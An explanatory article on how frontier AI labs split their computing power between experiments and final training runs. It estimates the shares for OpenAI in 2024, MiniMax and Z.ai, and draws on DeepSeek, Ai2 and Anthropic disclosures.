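# How frontier AI labs split computing power between experiments and final training runs

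## What AI labs use their computing power for

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, do nearly all of their work on large numbers of specialised chips. People in the field call the computing power of these chips *compute* and measure it in operations, hours of chip time or money. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the AI research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five labs had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, though most of these figures have wide margins of error. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of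 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

Epoch AI notes that a lab with one million H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's (OpenAI's best model in 2023) at the same time. No lab releases dozens of such models at once, so most of the chips must be doing something else. Some answer customers' requests, but the rest of the work is harder to see from outside. It includes the long and costly experiments that come before a lab trains the model it releases. The popular picture that Denain and Wu (2026) describe in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* leaves out these experiments and covers only training and running finished models.

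### From first idea to release

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development (design, training and enhancement) and deployment, when people use the model.

Design starts when a researcher suspects that a different network architecture, data mix or training procedure would give a stronger model for the same compute. Testing the idea takes little compute: researchers train one small model with the change and one without it, then compare the two. Labs run many such tests in parallel. When a change helps, researchers try it again in larger models, since an improvement in a small model can vanish in a big one. Before committing to the full training run, the lab checks the recipe at reduced scale in a *derisking run*, where mistakes waste less compute.

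Labs also use compute to produce training data. They have existing models write worked solutions, conversations or computer code, then train the next model on this *synthetic data*.

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start with random values. A training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text for weeks or months, on thousands of chips working together.

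A pretrained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. *Post-training* is the later training that makes it useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, a grader (a person, another model or a program that checks the result) scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into running the model to produce these attempts. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that post-training, which they call enhancement, typically takes much less compute than pretraining. That fits the chatbots of the time better than later reasoning models, which get much of their skill from long reinforcement learning.

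During and after training the lab also tests the model, both for skill and for dangerous abilities, and each test means running it again.

After releasing a model, a lab needs compute for *inference*, which means running the finished model. Serving customers is the largest use of inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but OpenAI alone serves around a billion people. Labs' own staff also use the models. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic told investors it increasingly relies on its model, Claude, to run experiments, generate training data, automate evaluations and write code.

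### How the uses group together

AI labs use computing power in two main ways. *Inference compute* is used to run finished models, and *R&D compute* is used to develop them, which excludes serving customers. The two overlap because generating synthetic data involves the same arithmetic as answering a customer. Purpose determines the category in these cases, so synthetic data and evaluations count as R&D.

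The split between serving customers and R&D varies by company and year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, after using a larger share for R&D in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds.

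Anthropic describes its compute as one shared resource for all workloads, and says that customers have consistently wanted more of it than the company has. A lab in this position that runs experiments is choosing to give up revenue the same chips could have earned, so one that assigns two thirds of its budget to R&D must expect a lot from that work.

R&D compute divides further into final training runs and experiments. A *final training run* produces the released version of a model and includes both pretraining and post-training. *Experiment compute* is all other R&D compute: small tests, derisking runs, synthetic data, evaluations, basic research and models that the lab never releases, including large ones trained to completion.

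### Uses that are hard to place

Release is a convenient dividing line because outsiders can observe it, but some models fit it poorly. An unreleased model may have written much of the training data for a released one, and a lab may sell a model to particular customers without publishing it. Denain and Wu leave such models out of their count of final training runs. They argue that this changes little because the companies probably made these models by giving released models a small amount of extra training. When a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, Denain and Wu count the base model's training only once.

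Timing makes the split harder to measure because a lab pays for a training run months before it releases the model. Analysts therefore have to compare a year's spending with the models released over a slightly later period. Denain and Wu match each period of spending to the models that appeared one quarter later. Epoch AI did much the same for OpenAI, counting models released from the end of the first quarter of 2024 to the end of the first quarter of 2025. If a lab trained a model in 2024 but held it back until late 2025, this method would count the training as experiment compute in 2024 and as a final training run in 2025, even though the lab paid for it in 2024. One large delayed model could noticeably change a lab's ratio in both years.

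Coding agents, models that write and run software with little supervision, are the hardest use to classify. When a researcher has an agent write the code for an experiment, the compute that runs the agent neither trains a model nor serves a customer. Anthropic counts internal use as R&D in its accounts, according to Tom's Hardware, which would make it experiment compute by the definitions above. But sales and operations staff also use Claude, for work that has little to do with developing models.

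AI labs' internal use of their own models once took very little computing power. Business Standard reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and that since April it has exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Those values are based on the prices customers pay, so they overstate the computing power used. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving its models. This markup is less likely to explain the growth.

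Better data may come from the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that the public should be able to track how compute is allocated, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and safety work about 6%. A single week is weak evidence for a trend. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload as R&D, external inference, internal inference, or monitoring, which includes the models that watch for misuse. A separate category for internal inference would at least make the agents' compute use visible.

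### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

The basic unit of computation is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Analysts measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An H100 can reach about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. A *chip-hour* is one chip in use for one hour, regardless of how much computation it does. The cost in dollars is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price per chip-hour.

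Chips never sustain their peak speed. They wait for data, for memory and for each other. *Utilization*, or MFU (model FLOP utilization), is the share of peak speed that does useful model arithmetic. Denain and Wu convert operations into money with a formula that contains all of these units:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At 25% utilization, an H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed, delivers about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP per hour (3,600 seconds). A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore need about 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 10% utilization, the same run would cost about $56 million.

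It is fairly clear that final training runs take a larger share of a lab's computing operations than of its computing budget, because they keep the hardware busier than experiments do. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs, during which the lab pays for chips that calculate little. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on final runs at 30% utilization and $9 billion on experiments at 15%. The final runs then take 10% of the money but about 18% of the operations. These numbers are only an illustration, and a final run with a lot of reinforcement learning would narrow the gap, since reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently. The difference matters because company accounts are in dollars, while regulators have tended to write thresholds in FLOP.

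Spending is also an imprecise measure of computing power because prices vary. Denain and Wu assume a price between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour, and Anthropic says that the compute it buys at short notice typically costs more per unit. The research and development expense in a company's accounts also normally includes researchers' pay, so it is not the same as spending on R&D compute. TechSpot reports that OpenAI had $19.18 billion of R&D expense in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, a main supplier of its computing capacity.

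### What a pretraining stall would be

For years, the reliable way to get a better model was to pretrain a larger one on more data. In a *pretraining stall*, larger pretraining runs no longer bring gains worth their cost. Labs would still pretrain models, but they would have no good reason to make each run bigger than the last.

A smaller run is poor evidence of a stall, because better methods also reduce the compute a run needs. Anthropic measures such improvements as "compute multipliers". Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) cites a video for investors in which co-founder Tom Brown explains that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers accumulate. Two independent multipliers of 4 would reduce the compute needed for the same model to a sixteenth. A lab with both could train a better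 model in a run a quarter of the old size, even though larger runs were as worthwhile as ever.

The size of a final training run can be misleading. Epoch AI judged that the final run for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. But developing GPT-5 as a whole probably took more compute, since OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributed the smaller run partly to market pressure, which left little time for a bigger one, and expected the next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. If a final run grows only because its post-training grows, the total can also hide a stall in pretraining.

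If a stall lasted, progress would have to come from a *successor paradigm*, a new main method of gaining capability that replaces scaling pretraining. Large-scale reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate among existing methods, but it still starts from a pretrained model, and a true successor might look quite different.

### What depends on the split

Denain and Wu found that final training runs took a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies they examined, including about a tenth at OpenAI in 2024. Analysts reached this finding largely from press reports and estimates of what each model took to train, so its reliability depends on those sources and on whether other companies' accounts agree.

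If it holds, it raises the question of why experiments use so much computing power when most of them test a single idea. The answer affects what would happen if pretraining runs stopped growing. A lab would then have compute to spare, which it could use for more parallel experiments, longer post-training or serving customers. Running twice as many experiments at once might bring much less than twice the progress, if they duplicate one another or the researchers cannot keep up. Faster research within the current methods might also do little to bring a successor paradigm closer, if that requires an idea that more chips cannot supply.

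If AI progress stalled while labs kept adding chips, they could use all of those chips for a new method as soon as someone found one. This *hardware overhang* would make the next jump in capability sudden. A rule that limits only the size of training runs would still let a lab use as much computing power as it likes for the experiments between them.

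## How the estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was made

OpenAI has not published how it divided its compute in 2024. The best-known estimate, from Epoch AI, is that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. Epoch AI divided the cost of the final training runs of OpenAI's released models, roughly $500 million, by OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute, roughly $5 billion. The spending figure came from press reports. Epoch AI estimated the training cost itself, using satellite images, rental prices and guesses about the size of each model.

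Spending can stand in for compute here because OpenAI rented nearly all of its computing power from cloud companies in 2024, so its bills for the year roughly cover what it used. The same estimate would be harder to make for a company like Google, which buys chips outright and uses them for years.

### The spending figures

OpenAI was raising money in September 2024 and gave financial documents to possible investors, and journalists saw them. Isaac and Griffith (2024), in *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year*, reported for the New York Times that the company expected sales of about $3.7 billion and a loss of roughly $5 billion that year. Weinberg (2024), in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, described the company's longer-term projections for the technology news site The Information. Epoch AI drew three compute figures for 2024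 from the two outlets' reporting:

- $3 billion of compute to train models
- $1.8 billion of inference compute
- $1 billion of research compute, amortized over "multiple years"

Amortizing a cost spreads it over several years of accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, so it treated the $1 billion as half of $2 billion in actual spending. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of R&D compute, and adding inference brings the total to $6.8 billion, or about $7 billion.

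The two-year schedule is a guess. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that the meaning of the research item isn't entirely clear, and that companies typically spread the cost of chips over several years. But OpenAI owned hardly any chips, so that explanation doesn't fit well. Perhaps the company had paid in advance for rented capacity, but nobody outside it seems to know.

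Even if the schedule was two years, doubling $1 billion to $2 billion also assumes that none of the 2024 charge came from earlier spending. If OpenAI had spent $1 billion on research compute in both 2023 and 2024, its 2024 accounts would show half of each year's bill, which again comes to $1 billion. OpenAI was growing quickly, so its true 2024 spending was probably between $1 billion and $2 billion.

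The three figures are at least consistent with the other documents. Siegler's *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* quotes The Information's finding that training and running models would take 60% to 80% of OpenAI's spending each year. Sales of $3.7 billion and a loss of $5 billion imply costs of about $8.7 billion. The reported compute items add up to $5.8 billion, or two thirds of those costs.

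### What GPT-4.5 cost

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the cost of the final training runs. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips that trained it than about the number of operations, so it priced the run as a rental:

cost = chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

Each input to the estimate had a low value and a high value, with a 10% chance that the true value was below the low one and a 10% chance that it was above the high one. The number of chips ranged from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on an outside estimate. The length of training ranged from 90 to 165 days, since training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. The price ranged from $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, based on a going rate of about $2.

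With values near the middle of each range, the run uses 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2.10 per chip-hour. That comes to 187 million chip-hours and about $390 million. The calculation doesn't require a utilization figure, because OpenAI pays the same for a rented hour however much arithmetic the chip does.

The cost is about $130 million with all three inputs at their low values and $1.19 billion, nine times as much, with all three at their high values. Both extremes are improbable. If the errors in the inputs are independent, the chance that all three exceed their high values is one in a thousand, and an 80% range for the cost of the whole run is roughly $200 million to $750 million. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that cost around $500 million to train. This is consistent with the middle case, but it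 isn't independent evidence because both estimates come from Epoch AI.

### What the other models cost

For the remaining models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP used in each final training run and converted them into dollars with standard assumptions about utilization and price. Denain and Wu later did the same for the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai. By their formula, 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, and the table applies that rate to Epoch AI's FLOP ranges.

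| Model | Range for the final training run | Cost | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $22–112 million | $50 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | $2–22 million | $7 million |
| Sora Turbo, a video generator | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | $2–225 million | $22 million |
| Five reasoning models, from o1-preview to the o3 preview | 1% to 30% of the base model's compute, each | up to $34 million each | $9 million together |
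| Other models, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o's compute | up to $112 million | $5 million |

The middle values are geometric means, which suit ranges this wide (the geometric mean of 1 and 100 is 10). Epoch AI presumed that the reasoning models were built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the table assigns three of them to GPT-4o and two to GPT-4o mini. For these models, the table includes only the extra training, because GPT-4o's own run already has a row.

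These models together cost about $95 million. Adding the middle case for GPT-4.5 brings the total to roughly $490 million, a little under 10% of $5 billion. The table is a simplified reconstruction that uses a single utilization and a single price, but its result is very close to the 9.6% that Denain and Wu give for OpenAI.

The utilization figure is uncertain. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a lower range than Epoch AI usually uses, because the H800 has slower memory and slower connections than the H100. On H100s, 25% may be too low, in which case these models cost somewhat less than estimated. Reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently, which would raise the cost, but Epoch AI thought it was a small part of these runs. Neither correction changes the total much, because GPT-4.5 makes up about four fifths of it.

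### Whether "a minority" survives

The research item and the cost of GPT-4.5 can each change the result considerably, so the table shows different values for both. A shorter amortization schedule means less R&D spending, so the final runs make up a larger share. The last column uses the highest FLOP estimate for every final run, at $3 an hour and 25% utilization.

| Amortization of research compute | R&D compute | Share with GPT-4.5 at $390 million | Share with GPT-4.5 at $1.19 billion | Share with every run at its highest |
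|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $4 billion | 12% | 32% | 52% |
| Two years | $5 billion | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Three years | $6 billion | 8% | 21% | 34% |
| Four years | $7 billion | 7% | 18% | 30% |

A one-year schedule contradicts the phrase "multiple years", but it is worth including because it gives the same $1 billion of research spending as a two-year schedule with steady spending.

So the share could plausibly be three times the headline figure and still be less than half. Only one cell exceeds half, and that would require about eight separate estimates to be wrong in the same direction, as well as the least favourable reading of the research item. A utilization far below 25% would raise the figures in that column further. The low estimate for GPT-4.5 lowers the share to between 3% and 6%.

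For final runs to reach half of the $5 billion, GPT-4.5 alone would have to cost about $2.4 billion. At $2.10 an hour per chip, that would pay for 100,000 H100s running for almost 16 months. OpenAI had far less chip time than that available for one model in 2024.

### Checks from outside the investor documents

In its work on who uses AI chips, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's fleet grew during 2024 from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 386,000. It based this on the electrical power that OpenAI says it uses, which is independent of the leaked spending figures. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, it would have had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s in the middle of the year. A run on 65,000 chips for 120 days would have used about a third of the fleet for a third of the year, or roughly a tenth of the year's chip time.

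That tenth is a share of all chip time, including time spent serving customers. R&D accounted for nearly three quarters of the reported compute spending. If it also accounted for that share of chip time, GPT-4.5 used about 13% or 14% of R&D chip time, and all the final runs together used about 17%.

This is noticeably more than 10% because of the price per chip-hour. OpenAI's fleet supplied something like 1.9 billion chip-hours over the year, so spending $6.8 billion would mean paying about $3.60 an hour, which is above the top of the range that Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5. Either OpenAI spent less than $6.8 billion, or it paid more than $3 for each hour of H100-level performance, perhaps because some of its chips were older and worse value. In both cases the final runs would take a larger share of the budget than Epoch AI calculated. The fleet estimate is also uncertain, but "between a tenth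 and a fifth" is probably safer than "a tenth".

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024, which leaked in 2026, offer another check. Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, made them public in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times independently verified the documents, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). OpenAI recorded $7.81 billion of R&D expense for 2024. That figure is an upper limit on R&D compute spending, because it also includes researchers' pay and other costs. Even at that limit, the final runs would have taken about 6% of the spending.

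One way to estimate compute from that expense is to subtract the other costs. The investor documents put staff at $700 million and data at $500 million for 2024, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Subtracting both leaves about $6.6 billion, though the projections left out the shares that OpenAI also pays its staff. A compute bill of $5 billion is well within the remaining amount.

The other way to estimate the compute bill is to assume that payments to Microsoft made up the same proportion of OpenAI's R&D expense in 2024 as in 2025, which was 55%. This gives a compute bill of $4.3 billion and a share of 11% for final runs. OpenAI may have relied more heavily on Microsoft in 2024, which would make the bill larger and the share smaller.

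The leaked figures for inference spending disagree widely. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* gives $3.77 billion for 2024, based on what he describes as internal figures for OpenAI's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. That is about twice what journalists had reported from the investor documents. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* cautions that nobody has officially confirmed the leaked payments between the two companies. The $3.77 billion also exceeds OpenAI's entire cost of revenue in the audited accounts, $2.65 billion, which is where companies normally record the expense of serving customers.

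One possible explanation is that OpenAI recorded some of its inference under R&D because researchers were running models to generate data or test them. In that case, the extra inference was experiment compute and the 10% needs no correction. If the investor documents instead had the right total but the wrong split, and serving customers took $3.77 billion of the $6.8 billion, R&D compute would fall to $3 billion. Final runs would then take 16% of it, or 42% with the highest estimate for GPT-4.5, so they would be a minority even in this worst case.

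### Forecasts, release dates and Microsoft's own customers

The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are forecasts. The audited accounts show revenue of $3.7 billion for the year, matching the documents' projection. But a company can more easily exceed its forecast for compute spending than for sales, and the audited R&D expense doesn't separate out compute costs clearly enough to show whether OpenAI did.

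The figures in the documents may also differ from cash spending. Siegler notes that OpenAI's projection of a profit in 2026 seems to depend on spreading the cost of training over several years. Epoch AI treated the $3 billion of training compute as money spent in 2024. If it was instead an annual charge, like the research item, actual spending was probably higher and the final runs took less than 10%. The Decoder adds that Microsoft appears to have counted some cloud services, provided as credits, towards its investment in OpenAI, which makes the price of that compute even harder to determine.

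Epoch AI assumed a one-quarter gap between paying for a model and releasing it, which it called a rough heuristic. The assumption hardly matters for GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, which probably trained between May and September 2024. It matters more for models trained near the start or end of the year. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so some of its training cost may belong to 2023, which would make the estimate slightly too high. Any large model that OpenAI trained in late 2024 and released after March 2025 would make the estimate too low. Epoch AI limited this problem for the reasoning model o3 by counting the preview that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

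OpenAI's $1.8 billion presumably excludes the computing Microsoft used in 2024 to run OpenAI's models under licence, in its Copilot assistant and for business customers on Azure. Epoch AI judged the missing amount to be significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own inference, because OpenAI's products reportedly brought in more revenue. Muppidi and Holmes later reported in The Information that, over three years, businesses bought more access to the models from OpenAI directly than from Microsoft, which supports that guess. The omission affects any comparison between developing OpenAI's models and running them, but not the 10%, which compares two parts of R&D.

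### Why OpenAI reported more training than research

The press reports appear to contradict this. They list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, so a casual reader would conclude that training takes most of the money.

The most likely explanation is that "training" means different things in the two calculations. Almost every experiment in this field consists of training a model, either a small test version or a full-sized one that the lab never releases, and a company could reasonably list all of that in its accounts as "compute to train models". Epoch AI's numerator includes only the runs that produced released models, and their $490 million is about a sixth of OpenAI's line item for training. The other $2.5 billion would have paid for training runs whose results the public never saw, or saw only later.

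The 3:1 ratio would compare final runs with experiments only if OpenAI had spent $3 billion on final runs, and GPT-4.5 would then have cost more than twice Epoch AI's highest estimate. The ratio is also partly an effect of the accounting, because the research item is an annual charge that covers only part of the spending. If that spending was spread over two years, as Epoch AI assumes, the actual ratio was closer to 3:2.

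OpenAI used the same two categories in its forecasts, which The Decoder reports as $10 billion for training and $5 billion for research in 2026. It is not known what OpenAI counts in each category, so Epoch AI added them together without trying to interpret the difference. A stock-market prospectus might explain the categories, but OpenAI filed its own confidentially, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company will not list this year.

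### Basic research and unfinished products

Epoch AI estimated spending on experiments by subtracting the cost of the final runs from $5 billion. It described the remaining $4.5 billion as research, experimental training runs and unreleased models. Some of that money may have paid for speculative work on new ways of learning, which could take years to lead anywhere, but some certainly paid for work on products that were not ready yet, including whatever later became GPT-5. The estimate is therefore almost no help in working out how much OpenAI invests in fundamental research, and a headline saying that most compute went to "experiments" could easily mislead readers about this.

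The objection is correct, but it applies to a claim Epoch AI didn't make. The subtraction shows how much compute went to something other than final runs, and that amount is the same whatever the compute was used for.

OpenAI's own categories are weak evidence of what its experiment compute was used for. If "research compute" means roughly what it sounds like, basic research took at most $1 billion to $2 billion, or 25% to 40% of R&D compute. The other $2.5 billion or so of experiment compute would then be closer to product development. This is little better than a guess, because the research item could include plenty of routine engineering and the training item could include speculative work.

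Better accounts might not settle the matter either, because the same work can change category within months. According to Epoch AI's article on GPT-5, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training until around September 2024. New techniques for reasoning models then made it worthwhile to scale up post-training. Testing those techniques a year earlier would ordinarily have counted as speculative research, but by the end of 2024 they had led to a product line of five models.

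The total is enough to work out how much computing a lab could redirect, or how much of it a limit on final training runs would not cover. But the mix matters a great deal for the chance of finding a successor paradigm, since a trial run for the next GPT model is unlikely to lead to one.

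## What other companies' disclosures show

The OpenAI estimate covers one company in one year. Checking whether OpenAI was unusual requires other companies' figures for both R&D compute and final training runs, and very few companies publish either. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Anthropic's accounts, public since October 2026, cover far more spending but don't separate out final runs. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) have published training figures for particular models.

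### MiniMax and Z.ai

The spending figures in these estimates are more reliable than those for OpenAI, because they come from listing prospectuses, where companies face legal penalties for false figures, rather than from leaked projections. The estimates of what the final training runs cost are no more reliable, because Denain and Wu had to calculate them from FLOP counts, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI's smaller models.

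The prospectuses didn't cover all of 2025, so Denain and Wu used different time windows for the two companies. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models released between October 2024 and September 2025.

MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the period its disclosure covers, and final runs took 22.6% of that, or about $32 million. Z.ai spent $216 million, and final runs took 12.3%, or about $27 million. Under Denain and Wu's mid-range assumptions, 10^25 FLOP of pretraining costs about $26 million. So the final runs for all the models each company released in a year used roughly 10^25 FLOP in total, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o alone.

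OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either company, but all three put most of their R&D compute into work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu conclude that the OpenAI result was not a fluke.

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one model, a video generator called Hailuo 02. MiniMax hasn't published enough about it for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu estimated a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million for its training cost, with a median of $18 million. The median is only a reasonable guess, which they defended by noting that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025 and that companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business.

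Without the whole Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the figures for Z.ai and OpenAI. This means the other models cost about $17 million. Adding back Hailuo 02 would raise the share to about 16% if it cost $5 million, or about 48% if it cost $51 million.

The 12.2% figure is too low for MiniMax's other models because Denain and Wu excluded Hailuo's final runs but couldn't exclude its experiments. If spending on those experiments was proportional to revenue, Hailuo took about a third of the R&D budget, and final runs made up about 18% of the rest.

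### How far the two estimates could be off

Denain and Wu handled uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing the utilization, the price per chip-hour and any unknown FLOP count at random from plausible ranges. The spread of the results gives the range for their estimate.

In each repetition, they applied one utilization and one price to all of a company's models. They reasoned that both depend mostly on the market and the period, so if MiniMax paid a high price for one run, it probably paid a high price for the others. Using the same values keeps the errors from cancelling out across models. Varying utilization between 15% and 35% and price between $1.50 and $3.00 is enough by itself to produce a 90% range from about half the median to about double it.

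That nearly matches the range Denain and Wu report for MiniMax without Hailuo, 6.4% to 23.5%. Better information about the size of MiniMax's language models would therefore hardly narrow the range, but a single invoice from its cloud provider would narrow it a lot. By the same reasoning, Z.ai falls between about 6% and 25%.

The article is also inconsistent about utilization during reinforcement learning, which it puts at 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The middle values are about 10% and 3%, so the same reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much under the appendix's range. The published shares probably rely on the appendix's range, since the appendix describes the simulation in detail. If so, and if reinforcement learning made up a quarter of the cost of Z.ai's final runs, using the main text's range would lower Z.ai's share from 12.3% to about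 10%. The difference would be much larger for a model that got most of its training through reinforcement learning.

The spending figures have problems too. In a separate breakdown of AI companies' expenses, Epoch AI cites the prospectus for $142 million of R&D compute at MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the same period plus the last quarter of 2024. The two figures conflict unless they count different things. If the $142 million figure is correct and MiniMax spent another $30 million in late 2024, its final-run share falls from 22.6% to between 18% and 19%.

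The same breakdown puts Z.ai's spending at $183 million in the first half of 2025. The total for the full window is $216 million, which leaves only $33 million for the second half of 2024. Spending could have risen more than fivefold between the two halves, but that would be a steep increase. If Z.ai instead spent $100 million in the second half of 2024, its share would be about 9%.

Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, but Denain and Wu's figure covers only its payments to outside providers. All of these corrections would lower the final-run shares. The main correction that could raise them concerns timing. If the companies paid for their models more than one quarter before release, the shares should be calculated using total spending from an earlier period, when both companies were probably spending less.

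### Whether followers need fewer experiments

Denain and Wu also used the three companies to test the idea that a company catching up to the frontier should need fewer experiments, and so should put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs. A company at the frontier faces many plausible research directions and has to run experiments to find out which of them work at scale. A follower can skip some of that work by reading publications, picking up rumours, studying how a rival's model behaves, or training on text written by the rival's model (*distillation*). Even knowing that something is possible helps, because it tells researchers where to look.

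If this is right, a lab's large spending on experiments also helps its competitors, who could reproduce its results for a fraction of the original cost.

MiniMax fits the prediction, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. It also seems to have had good opportunities to copy. Anthropic has accused it of a distillation campaign that extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which is slight evidence that Z.ai copied as well. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because a model can pick up that habit from AI-written text on the web.

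Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The ranges for the three companies overlap almost completely, and MiniMax's higher share comes mostly from Hailuo 02, the model whose cost is least certain. OpenAI is the only frontier lab in the comparison, so any difference could be specific to OpenAI in 2024.

A small budget could also produce the same pattern without any copying, because the minimum cost of training a competitive model takes up a larger share of a small company's money.

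The prediction is uncertain because copying can also reduce the compute needed for final runs. A company that trains on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, may need less compute to reach a given level of capability. If distillation reduces compute for experiments and final runs in the same proportion, the split between them doesn't change. The total R&D spending needed to match an existing model would be a better test, but it requires figures from many companies over several years.

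### Developers that publish the cost of a model

In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek published the cost of the model's training run. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rental rate of $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. Almost all of those chip-hours went to pretraining, and only about 5,000 went to post-training.

DeepSeek stated that its $5.6 million figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to measure its effect. Many commentators in early 2025 nevertheless quoted it as the cost of building the model. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute as at Z.ai or MiniMax, the work behind it would have cost between $25 million and $45 million. DeepSeek has not published the actual figure.

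Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its models along with their data and code, measured the environmental impact of both developing its OLMo models and running their final training. In a 2025 paper, Jacob Morrison and colleagues reported that development had about half the impact of the final training runs, which would put the final runs at about two thirds of the total.

This is the only case that contradicts the general pattern, but it is hard to compare with the others. Morrison and colleagues measured environmental impact, which follows electricity use, and idle chips draw less power than busy ones. Experiments therefore make up a smaller share of their figures than they would of a budget. Ai2 also released models of many sizes, some of them tiny, and a commercial lab would keep most of those as internal tests. Still, Ai2 builds on published research and isn't racing for the frontier,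 which is roughly what the catch-up hypothesis describes, so the high share it devoted to final training runs is mild evidence for that hypothesis.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its S-1 prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

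The breakdown of that money is partly an outside estimate. Tom's Hardware started with the $8.95 billion and subtracted the $2.38 billion cost of revenue, which is what Anthropic spends to serve paying customers, and up to $640 million for free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, since both subtractions are upper limits.

The 27% for serving customers covers only those who pay. Adding free users raises it to at most 34%.

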